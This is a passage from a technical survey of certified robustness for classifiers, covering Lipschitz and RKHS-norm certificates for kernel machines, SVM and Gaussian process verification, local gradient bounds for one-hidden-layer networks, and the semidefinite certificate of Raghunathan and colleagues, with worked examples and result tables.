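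All of this loss comes from bounding the two factors of a term separately. When the training point 1 is paired with itself, $A$ is largest at the edge of the ball and $E$ is largest at the centre, but the bound multiplies the two maxima. The product depends only on $\rho$, and calculus gives its extremes in closed form, so one could bound it directly. In this example, that would bring the certificate back to 0.72.

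Larger training sets weaken the certificate in a second way, because different pairs reach their extremes at different points of the ball and terms that should cancel no longer do. Adding two more copies of the training point 1 to the example, with coefficients 10 and −10, leaves the classifier unchanged because the copies cancel. But Proposition 2.1 adds up the large positive terms at one point of the ball and the large negative terms at another, so its certificate drops from 0.60 to 0.18. Hein and Andriushchenko acknowledge that bounding the sum element by element is pessimistic, and they think this is the most likely reason their guarantees were weaker for kernel machines than for their networks.

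The double sum is also slow to compute. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it has 3.6 billion terms, or about half that many if symmetry is used. The terms depend on the test image and on $R$, so each step of the search for the best $R$ needs a new pass over all pairs. The gradient at a single point takes only one pass over the 60,000 images. A support vector machine would need fewer terms, since many of its coefficients are zero, but Hein and Andriushchenko trained with the cross-entropy loss, which generally gives every training point a nonzero coefficient. Because of the computation required, they could compute the guarantees only for the parameter settings with the best test error.

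### A certificate from the RKHS norm

A kernel assigns to each input $x$ a feature vector $\varphi(x)$ such that $k(x, x') = \langle \varphi(x), \varphi(x') \rangle$. For the Gaussian kernel this vector has infinitely many entries, but calculations need only the inner products, which the kernel supplies. In the feature space the margin is a linear function, $g(x) = \langle g, \varphi(x) \rangle$, whose weight vector is $\sum_r \beta_r \varphi(x_r)$. The RKHS norm of $g$ is the length of that weight vector:

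$$\|g\|_{\mathcal H}^2 = \sum_{r,s=1}^{n} \beta_r \beta_s\, k(x_r, x_s).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far the margin can move between two inputs:

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le \|g\|_{\mathcal H}\, \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

For the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between two feature vectors is $k(x,x) - 2k(x,x') + k(x',x')$. If the inputs are a Euclidean distance $d$ apart, this equals $2 - 2e^{-\gamma d^2}$. The margin therefore stays positive as long as $\|g\|_{\mathcal H}\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-\gamma d^2}}$ is smaller than $g(x)$. Solving for $d$ gives the certified radius

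$$r = \sqrt{-\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\left(1 - \frac{g(x)^2}{2\|g\|_{\mathcal H}^2}\right)}.$$

A simpler version uses the inequality $1 - e^{-t} \le t$, which bounds the feature distance by $\sqrt{2\gamma}\, d$. The ratio of the feature distance to $d$ approaches $\sqrt{2\gamma}$ as $d$ tends to zero, so $\sqrt{2\gamma}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. The linearised radius is $g(x) / (\sqrt{2\gamma}\, \|g\|_{\mathcal H})$.

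In the two-point example, $\|g\|_{\mathcal H}^2 = 2 - 2e^{-4}$, so the norm is about 1.40. The certified radius is 0.53, or 0.50 in the linearised form. Adding the two cancelling copies leaves both values unchanged, because the norm depends on the function, not on how we write it as a sum.

The kernel's width limits these radii. A Gaussian feature vector always has length 1, so the margin can never exceed $\|g\|_{\mathcal H}$. The linearised radius is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$, and the other at most $\sqrt{\ln 2 / \gamma}$, however far away the boundary is. Hein and Andriushchenko set $\gamma$ to between 0.5 and 4 divided by the square of the mean distance between training images and their 40 nearest neighbours. At those settings the linearised radius is at most that mean distance, and with the narrowest kernel it is at most about a third of it.

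Working with angles removes the ceiling at no extra cost. To change the decision, a perturbation must turn the feature vector until it is at least perpendicular to the weight vector. The cosine of the angle between $\varphi(x)$ and the weight vector is $g(x)/\|g\|_{\mathcal H}$, and the cosine of the angle between $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x')$ is $e^{-\gamma d^2}$. Since angles obey the triangle inequality, the decision is safe up to

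$$r = \sqrt{-\frac{1}{2\gamma} \ln\left(1 - \frac{g(x)^2}{\|g\|_{\mathcal H}^2}\right)},$$

which is 0.58 in the example.

| Certificate at x = 1 | Radius |
|---|---|
| RKHS norm, linearised | 0.50 |
| RKHS norm, exact feature distance | 0.53 |
| RKHS norm, angles | 0.58 |
| Proposition 2.1 | 0.60 |
| Exact steepest gradient over all inputs | 0.67 |
| Exact steepest gradient within the ball | 0.72 |
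| True distance | 1 |

Even with only two training points, Proposition 2.1 certifies less than the exact global constant would. Its advantage over the RKHS norm is small here, and the cancelling copies reversed it. The two methods differ much more in how much computation they need. The RKHS norm also requires a double sum over the training points, but only once for each pair of classes, or 45 times for ten digits. After that, certifying an image takes little more computation than finding its scores.

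### Lipschitz constants of other kernels

The linearised certificate works for any kernel whose feature map has a known, finite Lipschitz constant. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, derived exact constants for kernels of the form

$$k(x, x') = \int \phi(\omega, x)\, \phi(\omega, x')\, dP(\omega),$$

an average over random features $\phi(\omega, \cdot)$. Earlier work typically had only upper bounds for such kernels. Under mild conditions, the constant is the square root of the largest value that the kernel's mixed second derivative takes when its two arguments coincide. For kernels that depend only on the difference $x - x'$, it comes from the curvature at zero difference, and it is finite exactly when the kernel's frequency distribution has a finite second moment.

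| Kernel | Lipschitz constant of the feature map |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ | $\sqrt{2\gamma}$ |
| Matérn with unit length scale and smoothness $\nu > 1$ | $\sqrt{\nu / (\nu - 1)}$ |
| Matérn with $\nu \le 1$ | infinite |
| Laplace, $e^{-d}$ | infinite |
| Random ReLU, hidden weights with standard deviation $s$ | $s / \sqrt{2}$ |

The random ReLU kernel describes an infinitely wide one-hidden-layer network with random hidden weights, in which only the output weights are trained. The classical bound for this network is $s$, since a ReLU has a slope of at most 1. The exact constant is $s/\sqrt{2}$, because the slope is zero when the ReLU's input is negative, which by symmetry happens for half of the random hidden weights and so halves the average squared slope. Using the exact constant instead of the classical bound makes every linearised certificate for this kernel about 41%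 larger.

An infinite constant rules out the linearised certificate, but not the one that uses the feature distance itself. For the Laplace kernel, the feature distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-d}}$, which has infinite slope at $d = 0$ but is still small for small $d$. Replacing the Gaussian kernel with the Laplace in the two-point example gives a certified radius of 0.24.

People often approximate such kernels with a finite number $N$ of random features, which turns the kernel machine into a linear model on $N$ inputs. It is an open question whether the Lipschitz constant of the finite feature map converges to the exact one. Reverdi and colleagues drew 3,000 random feature maps for each $N$, for Gaussian, Matérn and ReLU features on a one-dimensional input, and the 90th percentile of their Lipschitz constants approached the exact value as $N$ grew. This supports convergence, but a certificate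 for a finite model still needs a bound on that model's own constant.

The same inequality applies to deep networks in principle. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2018) treats a convolutional network as a function in the RKHS of a multi-layer kernel whose feature map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The network's RKHS norm would then be a valid Lipschitz constant, but it has no computable formula, unlike the norm of an ordinary kernel machine. The paper bounds the norm from below using gradients or adversarial perturbations and from above using the spectral norms of the layers, though only the upper bound could support a certificate.

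This difference is one argument for kernel machines as robust classifiers. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) points out that computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so one has to approximate it or build the network from special layers that may limit what it can express. Kernel machines are universal, meaning they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The paper trains them under a Lipschitz constraint and reports higher robustness than two earlier methods that constrain the layers of a network.

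### Verifying support vector machines

The certificates so far measure perturbations in the Euclidean norm. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents SAVer, a verifier for perturbations that change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. SAVer uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a computation on a set of inputs at once and returns a set guaranteed to contain every possible output. If every score in that set gives the same class, no allowed perturbation can change the decision.

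The simplest such sets are intervals. Each pixel becomes a range of values, and each arithmetic operation maps ranges to ranges. Each operation is exact on its own, but interval arithmetic treats a quantity that appears twice in a formula as two independent quantities. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, it puts $x - x$ between −2 and 2. The loss of precision is serious in a support vector machine because the same pixel enters the kernel once for every support vector. Proposition 2.1 has a similar problem because it allows a different perturbation for each pair of training points.

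SAVer therefore also represents each pixel as its central value plus a multiple of a symbol that stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. Each pixel keeps its own symbol throughout the calculation, so terms from repeated uses of that pixel can cancel. Nonlinear operations such as squaring introduce errors, and ordinary affine arithmetic would add a new symbol for each one. This would be too slow with thousands of support vectors, so Ranzato and Zanella collect all these errors in a single extra symbol.

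A two-class machine with four support vectors and a quadratic kernel illustrates the gain. Both coordinates of the input (5, 1) may change by up to 1. Intervals bound the score between −9.2 and 12.7, which leaves the class undecided. The symbolic form bounds it between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the class cannot change. Neither representation is always tighter than the other, so SAVer computes both and intersects the results. It also rounds every bound outwards to guard against the rounding errors that have produced false certificates in other tools.

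With ten digits, the machine uses votes from 45 two-class classifiers. SAVer computes the minimum and maximum number of votes for each class, and certifies the decision if one class's minimum exceeds every other class's maximum. This step can fail to certify a robust decision even if the verifier has the exact set of outcomes for each two-class classifier, because the vote totals don't record which outcomes can occur together.

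Ranzato and Zanella compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a verifier for deep networks, on the first 100 test images of MNIST. The table gives the share of decisions that each tool proved safe.

| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian SVM (SAVer) | Degree-9 polynomial SVM (SAVer) | Network trained against PGD (DeepPoly) | Ordinary network (DeepPoly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
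| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The Gaussian machine does well here, but each column's results depend on both the model and the verifier, so loose bounds may account for part of DeepPoly's 10%. Ranzato and Zanella also had to read the DeepPoly figures off published charts. The perturbations are small compared with the 0.1 per pixel that Raghunathan and colleagues allowed. Even so, a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of $0.03 \times 28 = 0.84$ to cover the largest of them.

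Verification took at most half a second per image with the symbolic form, and a few milliseconds with intervals alone. In further tests on all correctly classified MNIST test images, machines trained on more data were harder to prove robust. Ranzato and Zanella also ran the verifier on misclassified images, where it proved the decision stable much less often than on correctly classified ones.

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* is a 2023 paper on the same verification problem. Lagrangian duality moves the constraints into the objective with penalty weights, and any admissible weights give a valid bound on the worst case.

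### Verifying Gaussian process classifiers

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Conditioning it on training data gives a mean prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The mean is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, so bounds on kernel sums also apply to Gaussian process classifiers.

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, instead certify how many input coordinates an attacker must change, with no limit on the size of each change within the allowed range. Their guarantee covers every possible input, not just a ball around one test image. But it rules out only confident errors, in which the score moves from the level of the lowest 5% of training points to that of the highest 5%, or the reverse.

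The algorithm first bounds how far a change to one coordinate can move the score. It cuts the input range into slices and finds the largest increase each kernel term can contribute in each slice. It then bounds the weighted sum of these contributions over all values of the other coordinates. Finally, it adds up the bounds for individual coordinates, largest first, until the total reaches the gap between the two confidence levels. The number of coordinates in that total is a lower bound on how many an attacker must change.

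For full-size MNIST images of zeros and ones, the bound ranged from 15 to 76 of the 475 pixels in use, depending on the kernel's width. The classifier with the bound of 76 made no errors on the test images. Results on harder problems were much weaker. For threes and fives in 8 × 8 pixel images, an attack on the Gaussian process had to change at least three pixels, against two for logistic regression. On a spam dataset, the bound could not rule out a confident error from changing a single input. In one test on zeros and ones, Smith and colleagues attacked 470 confidently classified images. The bound was three pixels and the best attack changed five, so the true minimum number of changed pixels was three, four or five.

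As with Proposition 2.1, the bound loosens as the number of kernel terms grows. Smith and colleagues got the large MNIST figures by replacing 1,000 training points with four representative ones. In the journal version, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023) still describe the bound as arguably quite loose. They tried at most about 30 representative points, which may be too few for complex data. The method also handles only two classes.

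*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) computes the smallest and largest class probability in a region around a single test input. It uses branch and bound, which splits the region into parts, bounds the probability on each part, and splits further where the bounds are too loose. For any chosen error tolerance, the algorithm gets within that tolerance of the true values in finitely many steps. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) extends the method to several classes, to regression and to a wider family of kernels.

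In the two-point example, the theorem with the exact local gradient certified a radius of 0.72 because it applied the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path. Dividing the path from 1 to 0 into four equal pieces and using the steepest slope within each raises the certified radius to 0.89, and finer pieces bring it arbitrarily close to 1. This takes almost no computation in one dimension. For a 784-pixel image, however, halving the range of every pixel just once would create $2^{784}$ parts, so the algorithm has to reach a decision after splitting only a few of them.

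## Gradient bounds for a one-hidden-layer network under Euclidean perturbations

The gradient of a one-hidden-layer network has one term per hidden unit, whereas the gradient of a kernel machine has one per training point. There are usually far fewer hidden units than training points, so bounding the gradient pair by pair takes far less computation for the network. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a bound in their Proposition 2.2, again only for Euclidean perturbations, and compared it with the older method of multiplying the norms of the layers.

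### Bounding the slope of each hidden unit

Let $v_r = w_{cr} - w_{jr}$ be the difference between hidden unit $r$'s output weights for the predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$. The margin is then $g(y) = \sum_r v_r\, \sigma(\langle u_r, y \rangle)$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla g(y) = \sum_{r=1}^{U} v_r\, \sigma'(\langle u_r, y \rangle)\, u_r.$$

Its squared length has one term for every pair of hidden units:

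$$\|\nabla g(y)\|_2^2 = \sum_{r,m=1}^{U} B_{rm}\, \sigma'(\langle u_r, y \rangle)\, \sigma'(\langle u_m, y \rangle), \qquad B_{rm} = v_r v_m \langle u_r, u_m \rangle.$$

The numbers $B_{rm}$ depend only on the weights. The input enters through the slopes $\sigma'$, so it is enough to bound each slope over the ball. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the input by at most $R$ changes $\langle u_r, y \rangle$ by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$. If $\sigma'$ is an increasing function, the slope of unit $r$ therefore lies between

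$$s_r^- = \sigma'\big(\langle u_r, x \rangle - R\|u_r\|_2\big) \quad \text{and} \quad s_r^+ = \sigma'\big(\langle u_r, x \rangle + R\|u_r\|_2\big).$$

Both slopes in a pair are non-negative. A pair with positive $B_{rm}$ contributes most when both slopes are as large as possible, and a pair with negative $B_{rm}$ subtracts least when both are as small as possible. Adding up these worst cases gives Proposition 2.2:

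$$L_j(R) \le \sqrt{\sum_{B_{rm} > 0} B_{rm}\, s_r^+ s_m^+ \; + \sum_{B_{rm} < 0} B_{rm}\, s_r^- s_m^-}.$$

Dividing the margin by this bound and capping the result at $R$ gives a certified radius, as in Theorem 2.1. Because the bound grows with $R$, a binary search can find the best radius.

The proposition assumes that $\sigma'$ is continuous and increasing. The ReLU does not qualify, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth approximation called softplus:

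$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\big(1 + e^{\alpha z}\big), \qquad \sigma'(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}}.$$

Softplus approaches the ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha = 10$, the value used in the experiments, the two functions differ by at most 0.07. The slope of a sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent rises and then falls, but the argument still works if $s_r^-$ and $s_r^+$ are the smallest and largest slopes on the unit's interval.

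The double sum has $U^2$ terms, so doubling the network's width quadruples the computation. The networks in the experiments had 1,024 hidden units, so there were about a million pairs, compared with 3.6 billion for a kernel machine trained on all of MNIST. The first layer of a 1,024-unit network has about 800,000 weights on MNIST, so evaluating the sum for one rival and one value of $R$ takes roughly as many multiplications as running the network once. This made it practical to compute guarantees for many trained networks.

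### Multiplying the layer norms

A simpler bound needs no information about the input. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors $u_r$, and let $\|W\|_2$ be its spectral norm. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le \|v\|_2\, \|\sigma(Wx) - \sigma(Wy)\|_2 \le \|v\|_2\, \|W(x - y)\|_2 \le \|v\|_2\, \|W\|_2\, \|x - y\|_2.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the slope of the activation never exceeds 1, and the third follows from the definition of the spectral norm. The product $\|v\|_2 \|W\|_2$ is a global Lipschitz constant for the margin, so the certified radius is $g(x) / (\|v\|_2 \|W\|_2)$. One needs to compute the product only once for each pair of classes.

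Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm gives a looser bound that is easier to compute. For an $n \times n$ identity matrix, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{n}$ times the spectral norm.

For perturbations that change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$, Raghunathan and colleagues derive versions of both bounds with an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$:

$$g(x + \delta) \ge g(x) - \epsilon \sqrt{d}\, \|W\|_2\, \|v\|_2.$$

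The factor, which is 28 on MNIST, converts the largest change per pixel into a Euclidean length, so the certified change per pixel is 1/28 of the Euclidean radius. The bound is tight only if the network's most amplified direction changes every pixel equally. Raghunathan and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 500 hidden units in five ways, and their semidefinite bound was tighter than both product bounds on all five.

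Even under the Euclidean norm, the product is usually larger than the true global constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain that the two are equal only if the activation maps the direction that one layer amplifies most to the direction that the next layer amplifies most. An activation can only rescale each unit separately, so it can align these directions only to a limited extent. If the directions are random and each layer has one dominant singular value, the product is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer in a wide network. With five weight matrices, and so four activation layers, the total factor is about 100. Real weight matrices are neither random nor dominated by one direction, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the error for a trained network.

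Computing the global constant exactly would remove this error, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that this is NP-hard under the Euclidean norm, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to all $p$-norms. It also shows, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the input dimension $d$. If the hidden layer is small, one can still compute the constant by trying every combination of active and inactive units, but 1,024 units have too many combinations to try.

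### A network with two hidden units

An example is a network with two inputs, two classes and the scores $f_1(x) = \sigma(x_1)$ and $f_2(x) = \sigma(x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is softplus with $\alpha = 10$. The input weights form the identity matrix, and the output difference is $v = (1, -1)$. Softplus is increasing, so the network predicts the class whose coordinate is larger. At $x = (1, -1)$ the margin is exactly 1, and the nearest point with equal coordinates is $(0, 0)$, at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

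The spectral norm of the identity is 1 and the length of $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the spectral bound certifies $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The Frobenius bound certifies 0.5. For Proposition 2.2, the two weight vectors are perpendicular, so $B_{12} = 0$ and only the two squared slopes remain. The first unit has a slope of almost exactly 1 at $x$. The second is almost flat there, but a large enough ball includes points where it becomes active:

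| $R$ | Largest slope of the second unit | Bound on the gradient | Margin divided by bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1.50 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best certified radius is about 0.94. In the last row both units can be fully active, and the result matches that of the spectral bound. The product is the exact global constant for this network, so the improvement from 0.71 to 0.94 comes entirely from bounding the gradient locally.

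A better bound on the gradient could not close much of the remaining gap to 1.41. The gradient at $x$ already has length 1, so no choice of $R$ can certify more than 1. At $(0, -1)$, a distance of 1 from $x$, the margin has fallen to 0.07. It stays positive only because softplus never becomes completely flat. With a ReLU, the two scores would tie at that point and the true distance would be 1.

Removing inactive units can also tighten a bound based on a product of norms. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) uses ReLUs with an upper limit, so each unit's output is constant when its input is below zero or above the limit. If a unit's output is constant throughout the ball, one can delete its row or column from the weight matrices before computing their norms. In the ReLU version of the example, the second unit is inactive in every ball of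 radius less than 1. Deleting it reduces the product from 1.41 to 1, which certifies the full distance.

### Where the pairwise bound loses precision

Like the kernel bound, Proposition 2.2 can be loose because it treats each pair separately. The bound may use a unit's largest slope in one pair and its smallest in another, although the unit has only one slope at any point.

Adding copies of a unit that cancel each other also weakens the certificate here. If we add two copies of the first unit to the example, with output differences of 10 and −10, the radius from Proposition 2.2 drops from 0.94 to 0.50. The radius from the spectral bound drops further, from 0.71 to 0.04, because that bound depends on the sizes of the output weights but not on their signs, and so does not account for the cancellation. The pairwise bound accounts for most of the cancellation in small balls, where the slopes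 hardly change.

In large balls, however, the bound in Proposition 2.2 can be looser than the product. Take three hidden units with weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 60 and −60 degrees, and let all three output differences be 1. If the ball is so large that every slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1, Proposition 2.2 bounds the gradient's length by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, while the product is $\sqrt{4.5} \approx 2.12$. The gradient's maximum possible length is 2. Both bounds are valid, so a certifier can compute both and use the smaller one.

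### Local and global guarantees on trained networks

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the two methods on networks with 1,024 softplus units, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or adversarial examples. For each test image, they divided the global radius from the spectral product by the local radius from Proposition 2.2. The table gives the average ratio, so 0.25 means the global radius was about a quarter of the local one.

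| Regularisation during training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz (a penalty on squared gradients of score differences) | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local guarantee was better for every regulariser on both datasets. The improvement was a factor of nearly eight for dropout on CIFAR-10, but less than 1.5 for an unregularised network on MNIST.

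The Cross-Lipschitz penalty acts on the gradients at the training points. A network can reduce these gradients without reducing its layer norms by the same amount, for example by letting large contributions cancel or by keeping units in their flat regions near the data. The low ratio of 0.21 on MNIST suggests that the product bound misses much of the robustness gained in this way. Weight decay penalises the size of the weights directly, yet its ratios were almost the same as those without regularisation.

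The global figure is a product of norms, which may be well above the true global constant, and the local figure is also only a bound, so these ratios do not measure how much steeper the networks are elsewhere than near the test images. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates for a convolutional network, nearly all the looseness came from multiplying the layers, which is a reason not to credit the whole improvement to locality. The ratios also do not measure the absolute size of the guarantees, since a small ratio can accompany a small local radius.

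### Why the bound stopped at one hidden layer

Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global bounds would be too coarse for deep networks, but they did not extend their own bound to such networks. In principle the technique works for any number of layers, but it has to treat almost every path through the network separately. With two hidden layers, a path passes through one unit in each, and its contribution to the gradient contains two slopes. Two layers of 1,024 units have about a million paths and so about a trillion pairs of paths. The slopes in the second layer also depend on how far the outputs of the first can move, which requires another bound.

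Later methods avoid listing the paths by working through the network one layer at a time. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) bounds the local Lipschitz constant by determining which units are always active, always inactive or undecided within the ball. In the paper's experiments with deep networks, products of layer norms often certified radii close to zero.

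*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses slope ranges for individual units, as Proposition 2.2 does. At each layer, the method bounds how far every unit's input can move, derives the unit's range of slopes, and solves a small optimisation problem that carries the result to the next layer. The computation grows linearly with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani tested it on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a penalty on its gradients. Over 20 sampled inputs, the mean certified radius was 6.14 times that from the product of layer norms.

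*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* notes that approximating the true global constant within a fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, so no efficient method can guarantee such an approximation for every network. This is a worst-case result over all weights, and training can steer a network towards weights that are easier to bound. Brau and colleagues describe the product as overly pessimistic for networks trained without regard to it, but it is the basis for deep networks built with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

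## The semidefinite certificate for changes to every pixel

A bound on the Euclidean norm of the gradient must be multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, which is 28 on MNIST, to cover changes to every pixel. Raghunathan and colleagues avoided this factor by bounding the 1-norm of the gradient directly. For each pair of classes, they computed a single bound that holds at every input by solving a semidefinite programme (SDP), a convex optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Each step of the derivation replaces a quantity that is hard to compute with an equal or larger one, so the bound is always valid but can be loose.

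### From the gradient to a quadratic problem

The derivation starts from the fixed-ball inequality: the margin over a rival falls by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest 1-norm of its gradient in the ball. This already loses some precision, because it applies the steepest gradient to the whole path. With the hidden units' weight vectors as the rows of $W$ and the output differences in $v$, as before, the gradient is

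$$\nabla g(y) = W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, \sigma'(Wy),$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(v)$ is the diagonal matrix with the entries of $v$ on its diagonal. Raghunathan and colleagues let every slope in $\sigma'(Wy)$ take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the input:

$$\max_{y} \|\nabla g(y)\|_1 \le \max_{s \in [0,1]^U} \|W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s\|_1.$$

This step can make the bound much looser. Many units cannot switch on or off within a small ball, but the bound still allows for both states. It also allows for combinations of slopes that occur at no input. For example, two units with identical input weights always have the same slope, but the bound may use a slope of 1 for one and 0 for the other.

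The next step removes the 1-norm without any loss. The 1-norm of a vector $z$ is the largest value of $\langle t, z \rangle$ over all $t$ with entries between −1 and 1, which $t$ attains by matching the signs of $z$. The bound therefore equals

$$Q = \max_{s \in [0,1]^U,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s.$$

The objective is linear in $s$ for fixed $t$ and linear in $t$ for fixed $s$, so some maximum lies at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1 and every entry of $t$ is −1 or 1. Trying every slope pattern is feasible for 16 hidden units, which have 65,536 patterns, but not for the 500 units in the networks of Raghunathan and colleagues.

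Raghunathan and colleagues noted that the problem resembles MAXCUT, the task of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight. Both problems maximise a quadratic function of variables between −1 and 1, and MAXCUT is NP-hard. In 1995 Goemans and Williamson showed that an SDP overestimates MAXCUT's optimum by at most about 14%. Raghunathan and colleagues adapted their method, but the 14% guarantee does not carry over because it depends on the special matrices that describe graphs.

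To give all the variables the same range, write each slope as $(1 + s_r)/2$, with the new $s_r$ between −1 and 1. The problem becomes

$$Q = \max_{s \in [-1,1]^U,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} \tfrac{1}{2} \big( t^\top W^\top v + t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s \big).$$

### Lifting the problem to a matrix

Now stack the variables into one vector $y = (1, t, s)$ with $D = 1 + d + U$ entries. The objective is then $\tfrac14 y^\top M y$, with

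$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & v^\top W & 0 \\ W^\top v & 0 & W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \\ 0 & \mathrm{diag}(v)\, W & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The linear term $W^\top v$ has to multiply $t$, as it does in the formula for $Q$. The matrix printed in the 2018 paper attaches it to $s$ instead, which contradicts the paper's preceding formula and appears to be a misprint. Using the printed matrix could produce false certificates. For a single ReLU unit with input weights $(1, -1)$ and an output difference of 1, the gradient has a 1-norm of 2 whenever the unit is active, but the printed matrix gives a bound of 1. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) restates the programme with the term in the right place.

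The expression $y^\top M y$ is a sum of products $y_i y_j$, each multiplied by an entry of $M$. Collect these products in the matrix $P = yy^\top$ and write $\langle M, P \rangle$ for the sum of $M_{ij} P_{ij}$. The objective is now linear in $P$. A matrix of the form $yy^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, which we write as $P \succeq 0$. Its diagonal entries $y_i^2$ are at most 1, and its rank is one. The set of matrices with the first two properties is convex, but adding the rank condition makes it non-convex. Raghunathan and colleagues dropped the rank condition, which leaves the SDP

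$$S = \tfrac14 \max_{P \succeq 0,\; \mathrm{diag}(P) \le 1} \langle M, P \rangle.$$

Every vector $y$ in the original problem corresponds to an admissible $P$, so $S$ is at least as large as $Q$. A relaxation is an easier problem whose optimum bounds the optimum of a harder one in this way.

Wang and colleagues explain the extra freedom geometrically. Any $P$ without negative eigenvalues is a table of inner products between vectors, so the SDP replaces each number in $y$ with a vector of length at most 1. Because two unit vectors can meet at any angle, while two numbers of size 1 can only have the same or opposite signs, the SDP can find solutions that do not correspond to any choice of slopes and signs.

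The certificate follows directly. The classifier's decision at $x$ is safe against changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel if, for every rival $j$,

$$g_j(x) > \epsilon\, S_j,$$

where $S_j$ is the SDP optimum for the predicted class and that rival.

### Why any dual value is a certificate

A numerical solver approximates the maximum over $P$ iteratively. If it stops at an admissible $P$ whose value is below the maximum, the certificate could be false. Solving the dual problem avoids this because its values approach the same maximum from above.

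Choose any non-negative numbers $c_1, \dots, c_D$, one for each row of $M$. For every admissible $P$,

$$\langle M, P \rangle \le \langle M, P \rangle + \sum_i c_i (1 - P_{ii}) = \sum_i c_i + \langle M - \mathrm{diag}(c), P \rangle.$$

The inequality holds because no diagonal entry of $P$ exceeds 1. The eigenvalues of $P$ are non-negative and add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is at most $D$. The last term is therefore at most $D$ times the largest eigenvalue of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Writing $\lambda^+_{\max}$ for this value gives

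$$S \le \tfrac14 \Big( \sum_i c_i + D\, \lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) \Big).$$

The right-hand side is a valid upper bound for every $c$, so one can stop optimising at any time and still have a correct certificate, though a poor choice of $c$ makes it looser. Raghunathan and colleagues also show that the best $c$ makes the two sides equal, so solving the dual fully does not loosen the bound. They adjusted $c$ together with the network's weights during training, which kept an upper bound available throughout.

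The remaining numerical risk is an error in the eigenvalue. Raghunathan and colleagues computed it during training with the Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method that approaches the largest eigenvalue from below. The formula multiplies any error by $D$, which is 1,285 for an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. If the computed eigenvalue is too low by 0.001, the bound is too low by about 0.32. A strict proof therefore needs an upper bound on the eigenvalue.

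### A network with two inputs and two hidden units

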